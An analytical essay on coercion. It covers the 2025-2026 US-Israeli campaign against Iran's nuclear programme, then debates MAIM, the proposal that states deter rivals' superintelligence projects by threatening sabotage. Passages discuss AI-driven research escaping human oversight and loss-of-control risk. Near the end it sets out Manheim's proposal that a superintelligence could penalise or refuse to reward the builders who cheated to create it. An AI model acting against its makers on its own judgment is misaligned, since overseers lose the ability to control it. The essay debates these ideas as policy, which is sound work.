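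The two sides disagreed about inspections within days. The head of the IAEA signalled that his staff would visit the enrichment sites, but Tehran said they could do so only after a final deal, according to AP's *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026). The two sides had also kept trading strikes, and at the end of June they agreed to stop, according to The Irish Times' *More trouble in the Strait* (2026). The talks collapsed on 7 July. That month, American intelligence analysts judged that further strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

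In early December the talks were still stalled, and the two sides were striking each other less intensely than in the spring. An American naval blockade had turned back at least 163 ships, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. The blockade is punishment, since it does not stop Iran from rebuilding. Iran's top security official called the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable.

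ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) quotes Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, as complaining that whenever Iran negotiated, the Americans either started a war or broke their word. The complaint is self-serving, but Israel did attack in June 2025 two days before scheduled American-Iranian talks. By December 2026 the United States would have found it hard to convince Iran that complying would end the harm.

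### What survived

Iran probably still has most of its highly enriched uranium. In February 2026 the IAEA estimated the stock at about 970 pounds (440 kilograms) enriched to 60 per cent, enough for nine or ten bombs after a few more weeks of processing. The estimate rests on what inspectors knew before the bombing of June 2025. Jakes (2026) reported the figure in the New York Times article *Trump Vowed to Thwart Iran’s Nuclear Program* and concluded that the war may have slowed the programme but had not stopped it. In November 2026 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" over access (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

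The figures for missiles are also uncertain. Trump said that Iran had 18 or 19 per cent of its missile capability left, but in May The Washington Post reported a CIA assessment that Iran had kept about 70 per cent of its missiles and 75 per cent of its mobile launchers. Iran had also reopened nearly all of its underground missile stores.

By November American intelligence estimated, with low confidence, that Iran still had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026). i24NEWS's *Iran still holds half of pre-war missile arsenal* (2026) put that at about half of the pre-war arsenal. Iran can build 50 more a month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce 50 ballistic missiles a month*. At that rate, it would need two and a half to four years to replace a loss of 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, provided that it fires none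 and nobody bombs the factories. The loss is substantial, but Iran can still do a great deal of damage with the missiles it has left.

### Pape's escalation trap

Pape had predicted much of this difficulty. In *Israel's Futile Air War*, written for Foreign Affairs before the United States joined the first campaign, Pape (2025) argued that bombing could not reliably end the programme. Important facilities lay deep underground, and destroying the Bushehr power reactor, another possible source of plutonium, could spread radioactive fallout across the Gulf. Above all, without inspections no attacker could know what had survived. Iran then had 408 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and a bomb needs about 40 kilograms, so even strikes that destroyed 90 per cent of the stockpile would leave enough for one. Frustration would push the attacker to try to overthrow the regime, which air power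 had never done without forces on the ground.

Pape called this the "smart-bomb trap". By March 2026 he was writing of an "escalation trap", which he defines in *Eight for Eight* (October 2026). In this trap, a great power strikes a weaker state to coerce it, but the strike rallies the target and gives it new reasons and means to fight back. The attacker then escalates to regain control, and each step weakens its position.

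In the same post Pape says that all eight of his forecasts about the war came true:

1. If the United States bombed the enrichment site at Fordow, it would be drawn into regime-change bombing within about a year.
2. That bombing would fail, and Iran would take Hormuz.
3. About six weeks of bombing would not coerce Iran.
4. A blockade would not coerce it either.
5. The June negotiations would collapse almost immediately.
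6. Iran would take the military initiative.
7. The Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, would move to shut down Saudi oil exports.
8. Iran and its allies would squeeze oil exports to put economic pressure on the United States.

This is a good record, especially the second forecast, which Pape published three days before the war began, but he scored the forecasts himself. He dates the first to a class he taught in May 2025 and cites the Foreign Affairs essay as the published analysis, but the essay contains no one-year forecast. The eight forecasts also do not include the essay's warning that Israel's campaign would probably produce an Iran "now armed with nuclear weapons". Eighteen months later, there was no public evidence of an Iranian bomb.

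Several of the forecasts also overlap. The fifth and sixth come from the same post and came true on the same day, and the last two both concern oil. The eighth is open to dispute, because the American military says it has guided more than 4,000 commercial ships, carrying 2 billion barrels of crude, out through Hormuz in recent months.

Even if all of Pape's forecasts came true, that would not show that the trap caused the escalation. Pape thinks that fear about the surviving uranium made an attack on the regime look necessary. The Stimson Center suggests that overconfidence may also have contributed, because the United States had seized Venezuela's president shortly before. Pape's ninth forecast, that the United States will conduct limited ground operations in Iran, is a cleaner test. He considers the two months after the elections of 3 November the most dangerous period. By 7 December the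 United States had not begun any such operations.

### The case that the strikes achieved something

Enrichment depends on delicate machinery, steady power and sound buildings, and Zakaria argues that the June 2025 strikes probably ruined all three. Iran would need working centrifuges to turn its stockpile of 60 per cent enriched uranium into bomb fuel, and the strikes destroyed or badly damaged most of the plants that housed them. CSIS's *Would Air Strikes Against Iran Work?* finds air power consistently effective when it has suitable objectives, and wrecking an enrichment hall is a far more suitable objective than changing a regime.

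An attacker who can strike again whenever the target rebuilds may also turn a series of short delays into a long one. That requires good intelligence, and the search for new sites has already begun. Trump has repeatedly threatened to strike one called Pickaxe Mountain, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026). Repeated strikes are also expensive, and by mid-May the 2026 campaign had cost the United States $29 billion.

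The best evidence of a changed decision is the June memorandum, in which Iran agreed to at least dilute its uranium. But the memorandum also offered relief from sanctions, so bombing alone cannot explain the concession, and the talks failed before the two sides reached a final deal. On 7 December Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the country would rebuild the damaged installations with its own expertise, according to the Iranian state outlet Press TV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026). He may have exaggerated Iran's ability to rebuild on its own, but he gave no sign that it had given up its nuclear programme.

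## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

In March 2025, three months before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states threaten similar attacks on a rival's most dangerous AI projects. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, predicts that rivals would sabotage any state's project that came close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They want to turn that danger into a standoff in which nobody tries to build superintelligence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A "maiming attack" is any attack on a rival's AI project, from covert sabotage to missile strikes.

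On their account, a rival's project endangers other states whether or not the rival keeps control of the superintelligence it builds, since a state that controls one can dominate everyone else and an uncontrolled one is itself a threat. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja 2025), a reply to the paper's critics, gives the fullest defence of this reasoning. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even undermine its rivals' nuclear deterrents. The most likely route to such an advantage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and design their own successors. This could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, and would leave humans with so little oversight that even the builder's allies would have reason to worry.

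Hendrycks and Khoja think sabotage is feasible because frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in datacentres. The largest datacentres are too big and give off too much heat to be easily put underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A company could protect itself, but only by spending time and money that its competitors would spend on getting ahead.

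A state has less reason to start an AI project if it expects rivals to sabotage it. In Pape's equation, the threat lowers p(B), the chance of securing the prize, so MAIM works mainly by denial, although its name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff that rests on punishment. In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge this difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but they don't mention Snyder or Pape.

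The political scientist James Fearon doubts that losing the race would be so disastrous. In the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues 2025), he argues that even very advanced AI would not enable a reliable disarming strike on a well-prepared nuclear power. The attacker could not rehearse it realistically, and the defender could use decoys and keep its command systems off computer networks. If he is right, there is less reason to race or to sabotage. But Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that stability depends on what leaders believe about the technology, whether or not they are correct. In IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney gives a probability of about 70 per cent to the first premise of the argument, which depends on whether China's leaders come to take such a decisive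 advantage seriously.

### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible responses in an escalation ladder, a sequence from mild to severe. The steps do not all exert the same kind of pressure:

| Step | Effect on the rival's AI project | Type of pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reveals its progress | None by itself, but supports a threat |
| Covert sabotage | Slows it | Brute force if the builder blames bad luck; denial if it expects more sabotage |
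| Open cyberattack | Disrupts it | Denial if the builder gives up; brute force if it carries on |
| Physical attack on AI facilities | Destroys equipment | Denial or brute force, with some punishment |
| Threats to assets unrelated to AI | None directly | Punishment |

Critics have asked how a state could deter anyone with attacks that nobody can trace. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, since the risk of sabotage discourages a builder whoever carries it out. That is correct for denial, as long as the builder knows that sabotage is happening, but not for a demand that the builder stop in return for being left alone. The builder then has to know whom to bargain with, and an anonymous saboteur cannot assure it that the attacks will end.

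### Stopping a project that has begun

Preventing a state from starting an intelligence recursion is deterrence, while making it halt one already running is compellence. Most of the ladder is also compellence in practice, because after the first attack the attacker is demanding that the state stop.

In a 2025 RAND commentary, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued that even a credible threat of sabotage might fail. A state that halts its project to avoid sabotage loses roughly what the sabotage would have destroyed. Pape's formula has the same weakness, since denial works only if futile resistance does some harm to the state that resists.

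A threat of sabotage is less likely to stop a project the more the state has already spent on it. Suppose that superintelligence is worth 1,000 to a state and costs 100 to develop. Before the state has spent anything, the attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 10 per cent. Once it has spent 80, only 20 remains to be spent, so continuing is worthwhile at any chance above 2 per cent. If sabotage would cut the chance to 5 per cent, the threat would therefore deter the state from starting the project, but would not persuade it to stop after spending 80.

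Physical threats change the calculation, because a state that stops can use its datacentres for other work. If the datacentres are worth 60 and the state loses them when its attempt fails, continuing with a 5 per cent chance of success offers an expected gain of 50, but it requires spending another 20 and carries an expected loss of 57. The state should stop, provided it believes that stopping will keep the datacentres safe.

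Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. They argue that threats tied to an intelligence recursion would push the builder towards less risky methods, and that protecting the project would use up money it needs for research. They also doubt that any state would persist once it understood the consequences. The two benefits are plausible, but they would only slow and steer a rival, which is much less than a standoff in which no state attempts such a project.

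### Red lines

A red line is the act the coercer says will trigger its response. Hendrycks has proposed drawing one at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks this is far too late. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) sets seven conditions for deterrence, and the first three concern the red line. The rival must be unable to do what the coercer wants to prevent without crossing the line, the coercer must be able to see the line being crossed, and both sides must understand where it is.

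MIRI argues that automated research fails these tests because it differs so little from permitted work. Companies already use AI to write software and speed up research, and each new model does a little more. A rival could advance in small steps, none of them big enough to justify an attack. A foreign government has to judge these advances through spies, and even the developers can't predict exactly what a new model will be able to do. The model's abilities may also keep growing after its main training ends.

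The paper's remedy is to threaten maiming unless rivals accept inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something it can already find, such as ordinary AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, but that would be coercion by punishment.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need a precise red line. In their example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because perhaps no rival wanted to attack the grid badly enough. The threat of nuclear punishment can also deter even when it is unlikely to be carried out, while a mild threat of delay needs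 to be much more certain.

They argue more convincingly that states could clarify the line through continuing talks. They add that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, so rivals would have time to respond. If it turned out to be faster, states could draw the line earlier, with a wider margin, and support it with inspections.

MIRI proposes starting with red lines at the manufacture of advanced chips or at the concentration of computing power in large datacentres, both of which are far easier to observe than what a piece of software can do. But states would have to concede more to accept such a line, because they would also lose some of the ordinary benefits of advanced AI. And because chip factories and large datacentres already exist, enforcing the line would often mean making states give up what they have, which is again compellence.

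### Delay against enormous stakes

Even with a good red line, the threat has to be strong enough. MIRI argues that it probably isn't, and the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Sabotage is likely to cause delay, not failure. Developers watch their training runs closely and can return to an earlier version. Hardware is spread over many sites and differs from one to another, so an attack would probably damage only part of it, as Stuxnet did at Natanz.
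2. The prize is world dominance or permanent security, and the feared alternative is subjugation or destruction. Against stakes like these, a delay is a small cost.
3. To make the threat strong enough, the coercer has to extend it to assets outside AI or to general hostilities.
4. Denial has by then become punishment, with a much higher risk of uncontrolled escalation.

The second step is the problem of high stakes in Pape's formula. For the first step, MIRI also cites two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides slowed down but did not stop. Role-playing is weak evidence, and MIRI admits that the sample is small.

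But delay could matter more for AI than it did for Iran. An Iranian bomb would deter attackers even if it arrived five years late, while a state that wants an AI monopoly has to be first. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Delaney judged the United States and China to be only months apart. If so, a six-month setback might erase the leader's advantage. But the leader can sabotage the follower too, and if both lose six months, the gap stays the same. Delay also doesn't reduce the second danger in the original argument, loss of control, unless somebody uses the time to make AI safer.

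Hendrycks and Khoja see buying time as MAIM's purpose, and hope it will hold for some years, until states can verify each other's behaviour and enforce agreements. They write that if a rival protects its project and ignores every warning, other states will have confirmation of its intentions and can consider "sober next steps". They do not say what these steps are. By then sabotage will have failed, so other states can only accept the project, punish the rival, or go to war. The reply therefore leaves the last two steps of MIRI's argument largely intact.

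### Attacking a nuclear power

The United States and China can threaten each other with nuclear retaliation, whereas Iran could not threaten the United States that way. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, repeats the RAND commentary's view that a threat to sabotage a rival's AI project isn't credible. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war. A state that reached superintelligence unnoticed could then block any attack. The commentary warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side anxiously watching the other.

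Whether an attacker needs to hit hundreds of targets depends on its aim. Stopping one project, which is what Hendrycks and Khoja have in mind, might require hitting only a few large sites, while crippling a national AI industry would require hitting a great many. They add that the danger of a mistaken attack comes from the race to superintelligence, not from MAIM, and that without an agreed escalation ladder frightened states might go straight to war. It is fair to compare MAIM with the alternative, but MAIM also affects the danger. It discourages states from protecting their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, which leaves more for a nervous rival to attack. Mazarr argues that nuclear peace rested on the opposite condition, because each side knew that its weapons would survive a first strike.

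He also disagrees about how superintelligence will arrive. He expects thousands of small advances, uneven across fields and slow to turn into military power, so no single moment would offer total dominance or justify an attack. In early 2026 he saw no sign that either government expected a sudden strategic defeat. His case depends on recursion being gradual, which would undermine the case for a red line.

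The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, are more sympathetic to deterrence but expect it to weaken over time. As chips and algorithms keep improving, a dangerous system may eventually not need a huge datacentre. AI could also find and fix so many flaws in a project's software that hackers can no longer get in. If the other forms of sabotage fail as well, only missiles remain, a situation they call "dangerously unstable". A state might risk nuclear war by firing at a datacentre where it wrongly believed the most advanced training was happening.

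Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer is that protecting a project well would, in the near term, take a lot of time and effort and make the project less competitive. That supports MAIM as a temporary arrangement, but it also means that the middle options on the escalation ladder may stop working just as the stakes become highest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still don't reject deterrence, because an unrestrained race also raises the risk of nuclear war, and they can't say which risk is greater.

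### Iranian strikes on Gulf datacentres

The Iran war provided some evidence of how vulnerable datacentres are. On 1 March 2026, the day after the American and Israeli campaign began, Iran sent drones against American-owned datacentres in the Gulf, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Hindustan Times republished as *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). The drones damaged sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power and storage.

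Six months later, in September, AWS announced that it could not restore anything stored only in one of its three Emirati zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that customers' data was permanently lost. The March drones may not have caused all of the damage in Bahrain, since Iran said in July that it had destroyed Amazon's main data hub there with cruise missiles (TechSpot, 2026, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*).

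The strikes support Hendrycks and Khoja's view that datacentres are easy to damage and hard to repair. They also support MIRI's view that damaging sites does not necessarily stop the work. AWS customers had to move to other regions, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026), and those with copies of their data elsewhere could carry on. Amazon had committed $220 billion to expanding its infrastructure in 2026. A frontier AI project would be harder to move, because few places have enough of the right chips, but it would probably be better guarded than a commercial site within range of Iranian drones.

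The strikes look mainly like coercion by punishment, aimed at American companies and their Gulf hosts. They did not stop the American bombing, but they may have discouraged investment. OpenAI had agreed to be the first tenant of a vast new datacentre complex in Abu Dhabi but still had not signed a lease by September, though it may have had other reasons. The Emirates were considering underground datacentres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. If they can build them at a reasonable cost, one of the main reasons to think AI projects are vulnerable will weaken.

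### Resilience and Manheim's punisher

Several RAND researchers want states to protect their AI projects from sabotage. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they disperse, conceal and defend them in case the promise fails. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the American AI industry more resilient, whatever course the technology takes. Such defences apply denial to the saboteur instead of the builder, and a state that adopts them fully cannot also keep its projects exposed, as MAIM requires. Mueller notes in a chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a state has to pay for most defences in advance, and that attackers can look for whatever it has left unprotected. If an attack is cheap enough, even a tiny chance of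 success may make it worth trying.

David Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes a public agreement that anyone who breaks a treaty on superintelligence should lose more than they gained by it. The superintelligence itself, rather than rival states, would carry out the punishment. It would probably learn of the agreement from its training data and, if it shared ordinary human ideas of fairness, could refuse to reward the people who had cheated to build it, or penalise them.

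The proposal addresses the weakness that MIRI finds in MAIM, since the penalty is designed to be larger than the builder's gain. It needs no spies or missiles. Whether it deters the builder then depends on how likely the builder thinks the penalty is. If the penalty is one and a half times the gain, it deters only a builder who considers it more than two-thirds likely. If it is ten times the gain, a perceived likelihood above 10 per cent is enough.

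A builder confident of making an AI loyal only to itself would put the likelihood near zero. Manheim replies that an AI indifferent to promises and shared norms would be a disaster for its makers too, so they would be even more foolish to build it. This is a good reason not to proceed, but it persuades only builders who already doubt that they can control their AI. Manheim expects the agreement to shift incentives "at least marginally", and it would have to accompany other agreements because it sets no rules of its own.
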